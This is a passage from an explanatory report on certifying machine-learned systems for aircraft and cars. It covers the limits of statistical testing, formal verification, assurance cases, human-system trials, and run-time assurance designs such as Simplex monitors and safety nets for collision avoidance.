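The standard is also late. An older EUROCAE page gave a target of December 2025, the August 2025 presentation gave June 2026, and the annual report gave the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's own page, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. That date may just mean "2026", since the page also gives 31 December 2024 for a report that came out on 12 December. The first round of voting at SAE alone produced about 1,800 comments, so some delay is understandable. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

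Regulators can approve learned systems before the standard is ready. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for two time-critical jobs, starting with systems that warn of running off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

### How much testing can show

Suppose a system fails independently with probability $p$ in each trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a perfect record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

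$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system handles $n$ independent test cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. To show that a sign detector misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000, engineers would need it to detect 15,000 signs in a row. Even a detector twice as good as the target would usually fail this test, because it would miss 1.5 signs on average and have only about a 22 per cent chance of missing none. A fairer test would allow a few misses but use many more signs.

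The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Driving past the same 50 signs 300 times gives 15,000 trials, but a frozen network tends to repeat its mistakes, so the later passes add much less evidence than the first.

The numbers become impossible for the most dangerous failures:

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
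| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to reach three billion hours. Kalra and Paddock similarly calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at this level of confidence, that they were no more deadly than American drivers.

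The draft standard's ceiling, assurance level C, normally corresponds to major failures in large aircraft. That is about the last row where testing alone might be practical, since a hundred aircraft flying nonstop could complete 300,000 hours in about four months. The match between the ceiling and the limit of practical testing may be a coincidence, but it makes the ceiling look sensible. Above it, engineers would need some other kind of evidence.

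Engineers can reduce the number of trials by using Bayes' rule to combine test results with what they already know about how they built the system and how similar systems have performed. But if the target is one failure in a billion hours and they can test for only a million hours, almost all of their confidence has to come from what they believed before testing, and nobody has much experience of learned systems at that level of safety.

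Engineers can also run more trials in simulation and concentrate on difficult cases. If all the dangerous failures occur in low sun on wet tarmac, and those conditions occur in one taxi run in 1,000, testing only in those conditions is 1,000 times as efficient. This works only if the engineers know where the failures are and the simulator reproduces whatever causes them. A large update makes the old test results less reliable, unless the engineers can show that the change doesn't affect those results.

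### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a network follows a rule for every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tested. Most networks of the kind discussed here contain units that output $\max(0, z)$, so each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input along unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear and fairly easy to analyse.

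Take a tiny network with an input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 1-2x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the rule is that $y$ must never exceed 1. If $x$ is at least 0.5, $h_2$ is zero and $y = 2x-1$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is smaller, $h_1$ is zero and $y = 1-2x$, which is also at most 1. These two cases prove the rule for infinitely many inputs. A quicker method is to find the maximum of each unit separately and add them. Each unit can reach 1, so this shows only that $y$ is at most 2, which doesn't prove the rule. The bound is too loose because the two units can't be large at once.

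In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to apply this kind of reasoning to collision avoidance. Engineers had tried replacing a 2-gigabyte table of advisories for drones with 45 small networks that took up about 3 megabytes in total. Each network received the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft and scored five options, such as a weak left turn or no turn. One rule was that the network must not output that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

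Each network had 300 units, which allows up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off. Reluplex avoids trying them all by splitting a unit into two cases only when necessary. It proved several of the rules and found an input that broke another. Engineers can use such an input to correct the network. A single proof could still take more than a day.

Newer methods calculate rough bounds quickly and split cases only where the bounds are too loose. By 2025, the best tools could check some image networks with millions of parameters, but the rules they can prove for these networks are much weaker. A typical proof shows that the network's answer for one picture stays the same if each pixel becomes very slightly brighter or darker. Such a proof can hold even when the answer is wrong, for example when the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

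The difficulty of formal verification depends on the kind of input as well as the size of the network. In collision avoidance, the inputs are a few numbers with clear meanings, so engineers can specify a condition such as "straight ahead and approaching" exactly. But nobody can specify exactly which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Formal verification therefore suits a component that chooses a manoeuvre much better than one that interprets a camera image.

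A proof can also fail to hold for the real system. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding in computer arithmetic can make a network break a rule that a verifier had proved it would obey in exact arithmetic. This is one reason for EASA's second round of verification. Even if a collision-avoidance network obeys every rule, a collision can still happen if the pilot turns the opposite way from its advice.

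### Assurance cases

Engineers need to combine proofs, tests and records of the data to judge whether the system is safe enough. They can do this with an assurance case, which consists of a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each smaller claim.

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a six-stage method for building such cases for learned components. For the sign detector, the engineers would first state its role and the safety requirements it inherits from the aircraft. They would then turn these into requirements for the network, such as at most 2 misses per 10,000 signs. The next three stages cover data, training and verification, and the last covers the model's behaviour once it is part of the aircraft. At each stage, the engineers write down why the evidence supports the claim. If the test set contains few signs in snow, they have to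 collect more, narrow the claim or justify the gap.

The stages of AMLAS closely resemble those of EASA's W-shaped process. The main difference is that EASA lists objectives to meet, while AMLAS requires an argument that a reviewer can challenge. A team could meet a requirement to document its data without explaining why 100 pictures of snow at night are enough.

A written argument can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished shortly before the accident, had missed the danger, partly because people had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. The team that writes an assurance case usually wants the system approved, so the case needs a reviewer whose job is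 to look for what it leaves out.

The car industry's standard ISO 21448 (2022) deals with a related problem, in which a car is dangerous even though none of its parts is broken. Ford's cruise control, described earlier, could fail to brake for a stationary car while working exactly as specified. The standard classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers try to make known hazardous situations safe and search for unknown ones through tests and driving.

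AMLAS gives more detail about data and training, while ISO 21448, the car standard, covers the whole function, including foreseeable misuse such as driver inattention. AMLAS mostly takes its safety requirements from an earlier analysis of the system. If that analysis assumes an attentive driver, a sound argument about the network won't reveal that the driver may stop watching the road.

### Testing the person and the system together

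The sign detector's safety analysis represents the pilot mainly by a reaction time of 3 seconds. If the pilot takes more than about 4.2 seconds, the aircraft will pass the sign even if the network detects it instantly at 85 metres. The driver studies described earlier found that some responses were much slower than usual, so a fixed reaction time may understate the risk.

The analysis also assumes that she is looking for signs herself, with the alert as an extra layer of protection, so it counts a missed sign as a minor failure. Months of reliable alerts could lead her to look less carefully, and the network's own tests would not show this. A missed sign would then no longer be minor, and the network should have had a stricter target.

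Some existing rules take the crew into account. US and European rules for large aircraft require cockpit equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and lets the crew intervene appropriately. Manufacturers show this partly by having pilots use the equipment in simulators. EASA's framework for AI includes human factors, and in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests asking whether that person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. But the SAE and EUROCAE standard will leave out human factors at first, and EUROCAE's report on them is also still a draft.

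US defence researchers have tried to make trust part of testing. In 2023, the Pentagon's research office and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of measuring whether a system deserves trust and whether its operators' trust matches what it can do. In 2025, the centre published a guidebook for developers and testers of autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both the system's reliability and operators' trust.

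This is a better goal than measuring the machine alone, but trust ratings are weak evidence of how people will act. Testers also need to record what operators do with right and wrong outputs under a realistic deadline. The guidebook gives advice on testing and doesn't show that operators rely more appropriately on weapons tested this way.

The $3/n$ limit also applies to joint tests. Suppose an airline wants to show that pilots will notice at least 95 per cent of the signs that the detector misses. With no failures allowed, it needs 59 pilots, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. Each pilot can be surprised only once, because after the first missed sign she will be watching for the next. If the airline tested 30 pilots, the number in the icing experiment described earlier, and none failed, a failure rate of almost 10 per cent would still be plausible.

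Surprise failures in the test should also be as rare as they would be in service. At 2 misses per 10,000 signs and two signs per flight, a pilot would see one miss in about 2,500 flights. Testers can't run that many simulator flights for each miss, so they have to insert failures much more often. Pilots in a simulator also expect trouble, so they will probably do better than a tired crew at the end of an uneventful month.

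The randomised trial with Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers came closer to a realistic joint test because it used live calls. The trial was possible because the alerts only added to the dispatchers' normal work. Withholding collision advisories from half of all pilots would be unethical. For the sign detector, an airline could run the network silently for a few months and record how early pilots slow down for signs. It could then switch on the alerts and check whether pilots begin to brake later, which would be an early indication that they had stopped looking for the signs themselves.

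## How can its behaviour be limited while it is running?

Engineers can sometimes stop a learned system's mistakes from doing harm, even though they can't test the system for long enough to rule out rare catastrophic ones. In run-time assurance, a simpler component monitors the learned one and takes over when the system nears a safety limit. Engineers then have to verify only the simpler component.

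### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly, but want to use a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and a simple check then confirms that the list is in order. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

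Commands to an aircraft or a car are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is right. Sha's solution is to reject any command that might take the vehicle to a state the backup controller couldn't handle, and accept the rest.

A Simplex system for a learned controller has four parts. The learned controller runs the vehicle in normal operation, and a simple, verified controller is the fallback. A monitor tracks the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and a switching rule determines which controller's command takes effect.

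Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the Boeing 747's control laws. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. The unverified component can also be a person. After surgery, hospital patients can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe whatever they do. The F-16's ground collision system likewise takes over from a human pilot.

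### When the switch must come

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish between states that break no limit now and states that are actually safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. A state $x$ is safe only if the fallback, taking over at that moment, would keep the vehicle within its limits from then on:

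$$\phi_b(t;\,x) \in \text{limits} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

Here $\phi_b(t; x)$ is the state the vehicle reaches after the fallback has controlled it for $t$ seconds. If a car is approaching a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $a$, the condition is that the wall is at least $v^2/2a$ away. At 30 metres per second and a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, that distance is 75 metres.

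The monitor must switch to the fallback while the vehicle is still in a safe state. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a simple rule for when to switch. The monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would produce one time step ahead. If that state is safe, the command goes through, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The monitor must predict one step ahead because its next chance to switch comes one step later.

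Engineers can calculate the safe states beforehand. This makes the check quick but, for complicated vehicles, often excludes many states that are safe. They can also have the monitor simulate the fallback manoeuvre as it runs. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

### Why short deadlines favour automatic intervention

Suppose two aircraft are closing at 200 metres a second. The fallback manoeuvre needs 4 seconds to avoid a collision, and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The switch must come at a distance of

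$$200 \times (4 + 0.1) = 820 \text{ metres}$$

If the system instead alerts a person and waits 2.5 seconds for her to respond, the alert must come at $200 \times (4 + 0.1 + 2.5) = 1{,}320$ metres.

The extra 500 metres may not be available. If the sensors first detect the other aircraft at 1,000 metres, the collision is 5 seconds away. An automatic system still has time to act, but a person would have only 0.9 seconds to respond.

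The figure of 2.5 seconds is also too low for some people. In the earlier calculation for drivers in dense traffic, one in 20 took longer than about 5.7 seconds to take over. If pilots' response times had the same long tail, the alert would have to come at 1,960 metres to give 95 per cent of them enough time.

An earlier alert causes more false alarms, because the monitor has to predict further ahead. Suppose the aircraft must stay 100 metres apart, and the error in the predicted gap grows by 10 metres for each second of look-ahead. The automatic system must intervene whenever the predicted gap is below 141 metres. If it waits for a person to act, it must alert her whenever the predicted gap is below 166 metres. If gaps of all sizes are equally common, alerting a person causes about 60 per cent more false alarms.

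The example leaves out errors in the measured distance, delays in the computer and the flight controls, changes of course by the other aircraft, and the separation the aircraft must keep. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 50 metres and the delays add 0.3 seconds, the automatic switch moves from 820 to 930 metres. The example also assumes the fallback works from that position and always takes 4 seconds.

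When the deadline is short, waiting for a person uses up time needed for the manoeuvre. Automatic intervention is attractive when there is too little time for a person to act and a needless intervention does little harm, so a short deadline alone doesn't justify an automatic missile launch.

### A monitor that brakes less often

Engineers who can't calculate the safe states exactly have to err on the side of caution. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules become more conservative when the mathematical description of the safe states is restrictive. It adds that safety filters, which alter a controller's commands near a limit, can chatter (start and stop intervening in quick succession). Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design, which keeps the fallback in control until a stated release condition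 is met. Latching prevents chatter but makes each needless intervention last longer.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to make a self-driving car's monitor less cautious. (This is Ayoosh Bansal's group, which did not carry out the studies of updates and explanations described earlier.) They build on Perception Simplex, which adds a conventional obstacle detector to a learned driving system. The conventional detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height $y$ satisfies

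$$y \ge kx + b$$

The constants $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres, the guarantee covers an obstacle 1 metre high up to 80 metres away. If one ignores delays, a car travelling at about 31 metres per second can stop within that distance by braking at 6 metres per second squared. Engineers can therefore set a speed below which the car will always stop in time.

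The conventional detector has no information about lanes, so the car may make an emergency stop for an object beside its path. Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

Designers normally keep learned outputs out of a safety monitor, because an error in a learned output could disable the monitor. Synergistic Simplex allows the monitor to use a learned output only if it is independent of the function being monitored, meaning that neither feeds into the other. A monitor for obstacle detection can use lane detection, which meets this condition. It may not use the output of an earlier processing step that the learned obstacle detector also depends on, since a fault in that step could disable both the detector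 and the monitor.

The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator, running each system 10 times in each situation. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road.

| Situation | Result | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane | runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
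| Obstacle in the car's lane | routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle close by in the next lane | runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle close by in the next lane | routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Lane information made the monitor much less disruptive, though completed routes still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. No car with a monitor completed the route when the obstacle was in its own lane, partly because the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped. In a separate simulator, the monitor sent the obstacle's position to a planning program, which could then find a way round it, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. The researchers haven't tested lane information and replanning together in one driving system.

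The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, obstacles don't move and the lane boundaries are right. The assumption about lane boundaries matters more than the researchers suggest. Suppose the learned system misses a parked lorry and also gets the position of the car's lane wrong, so that the lorry appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, while Synergistic Simplex might only ease off the accelerator.

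Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error causes a failure by itself, $f_2$ the chance that an unprotected obstacle error does, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane error misleads the monitor. According to the paper's formulas, if both errors occur, the chance of failure is $f_1$ with Perception Simplex and

$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1 - f_1)$$

with Synergistic Simplex. The researchers call the added risk marginal, but it depends on the numbers. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance of failure rises from 20 to 56 per cent. It would be 92 per cent with no monitor. How much this matters depends on how often both errors occur together, and low sun or heavy rain could cause both, because lane and obstacle detection use the same sensors.

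### What a monitor can miss

A monitor that relies on the same faulty sensor as the learned controller will miss the errors the sensor causes. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these mistakes at random. A dangerous mistake then gets through about once in a million hours. If 1 in 100 of the mistakes comes from a sensor fault that also keeps the monitor from detecting it, a mistake gets through about every 91,000 hours, 11 times as often. A second kind of sensor reduces this risk, and so does a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but with more false alarms.

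Damage to the vehicle can also make the fallback inadequate. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how a system responds, so that a Simplex design for the intact system no longer works. If wing damage stretched the 4-second manoeuvre to 5 seconds, the aircraft in the example would have to switch at 1,020 metres, so a monitor set to 820 metres would switch too late.

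The monitor may contain mistakes of its own. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks whether a monitor's code carries out its rule, but not whether the rule is the right one. The tool works with Copilot, a programming language and compiler that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Testing uncovered several bugs in Copilot, which its developers have since fixed. In one, the code for finding the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0.

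Some requirements are impossible to monitor. According to Zheng and colleagues, a requirement may depend on hidden physical states, future behaviour or information that isn't available while the system runs, or it may take too long to check. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a rule that a wingman aircraft must stay at least 30 metres from its leader, which a monitor can enforce by measuring the distance between them. But a monitor can't check in a similar way whether a lorry that a classifier labels as harmless is carrying ammunition.

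Other tasks have no safe fallback. A car can usually stop, and Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane may be able to circle safely instead. But a program that advises dispatchers on whether to send the last ambulance has no such option, because either choice may lead to a death. In cyber defence, disconnecting a hospital's server may stop an intruder but also cut doctors off from patients' records. An organisation can still set a default action for such cases, but it has to weigh the harms of each choice and can't guarantee that the default will be safe.

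### Safety nets for known errors

If engineers already know which inputs a network gets wrong, they can store the correct answers for those inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simplified research versions of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xa. According to the paper, even a heavily reduced advisory table for the drone version would need at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while recent flight management computers offer 512 megabytes. The small networks described earlier can replace such a table, but they make some errors.

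The researchers ran each trained network on every combination of inputs in the table and compared its answer with the table's. They saved the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In use, the system first checks whether there is a saved answer for the situation and uses the network only if there isn't.

| Version | Grid points | Network right | Saved answers, roughly | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
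| Horizontal (turns) | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 7,500 | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical (climbs and descents) | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 810,000 | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's answer at every grid point. It answers in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, whereas ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

The guarantee doesn't cover situations between grid points, which the system rounds to the nearest point. If the advice changes from "climb" to "descend" between two neighbouring points, rounding may select the wrong advice. The guarantee also ensures only that the system's advice matches the table, so any bad advice in the table remains. A faulty altitude reading would still lead the system to give advice suited to the wrong altitude.

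The safety nets save less memory than they seem to, because an ordinary array storing a one-byte advisory at each grid point would be smaller than either of them, at about 2 mebibytes for the horizontal version and 35 for the vertical one. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical version to about 20 mebibytes. The method may save more on the full ACAS X, which has many more grid points. The horizontal version, for instance, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet a second, while the real standards cover speeds up to 600 knots.

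### What the partner sees

Run-time assurance makes some of a learned partner's behaviour more predictable. A pilot can know that a learned wingman should never come within 30 metres of her, even if she doesn't know how it will manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the main controller. So after an update, the pilot's knowledge of the wingman's habits may be out of date, but she can still rely on the 30-metre limit.

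The intervention itself may surprise her, because a wingman that has been flying smoothly may suddenly turn away. She could mistake this for a malfunction or a reaction to an enemy. The airline pilots Sarter and Woods studied had similar trouble with mode changes. A distinctive sound that always meant "avoiding a collision" would probably be enough to prevent the confusion, as long as the fallback always responded in the same way.

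Small corrections may be a bigger problem because the partner might not notice them. Some filters change a command only as much as safety requires. If the learned controller gets worse and the filter corrects it 50 times an hour instead of 5, the flight may look as smooth as before. Bainbridge worried about this kind of automation, which hides a developing fault by compensating for it. A display could show the rate of corrections during the flight, and engineers could review the rate afterwards.

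A safety net may also lead people to take less care. If it prevents 90 per cent of the accidents it was designed for, people would have to make ten times as many of the relevant mistakes to cancel the benefit. But any loss of care makes accidents outside its scope more likely. A driver whose car reliably brakes for obstacles may watch the road less and fail to notice that the car is drifting into the wrong lane. Joint tests of the person and the system should therefore include failures that the monitor doesn't cover.

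### Who has the final say?

Airbus puts hard limits on what a pilot can make the aircraft do, while the Boeing 777 uses soft limits (Aviation Today, 1999). A hard limit stops the pilot from exceeding a load of 2.5 G, although the structure could probably withstand about 3.8 G given its safety margin. The Boeing 777 instead sounds warnings and makes the controls heavier as the pilot approaches a limit. With hard limits, a frightened pilot can pull back fully without overstressing the aircraft, whereas soft limits let her use the extra margin if she would otherwise hit a mountain.

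A monitor should generally overrule a learned controller, and Zheng and colleagues recommend making the controller's authority conditional on the monitor's checks. It is harder to decide whether a monitor should overrule a person. A morphine pump should withhold a dangerous dose however often the patient presses the button, but the pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX flights were right to resist MCAS.

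The monitor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right in these disagreements. Suppose it is right in 99 of 100 interventions, and a pilot objects to the one wrong intervention and to 4 of the right ones. The monitor is then right in only 4 of the 5 cases where she objects. By the rule for responding to alarms, it should still prevail if a collision is more than a quarter as bad as a needless manoeuvre, and a collision is obviously worse than that. For a weapon, the same calculation can mean that the human should prevail, as the Patriot shootdowns suggest.

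Timing also affects whether an override makes sense. In the two-aircraft example, the monitor intervenes at 820 metres because the fallback may no longer work a tenth of a second later. If the pilot cancels the intervention then, the system can't safely offer it again. She has to be sure that the threat isn't real or that she has a better manoeuvre, and she has no time to check either.

Designers could therefore warn the pilot at 1,320 metres and intervene automatically at 820. She would have 2.5 seconds to manoeuvre or cancel the intervention, and if she did neither, the fallback would take over. This gives her some authority without making safety depend on her response, but it works only if the sensors can detect the other aircraft at 1,320 metres. If they can't, the designers have to decide before the flight whether the pilot can overrule the monitor.
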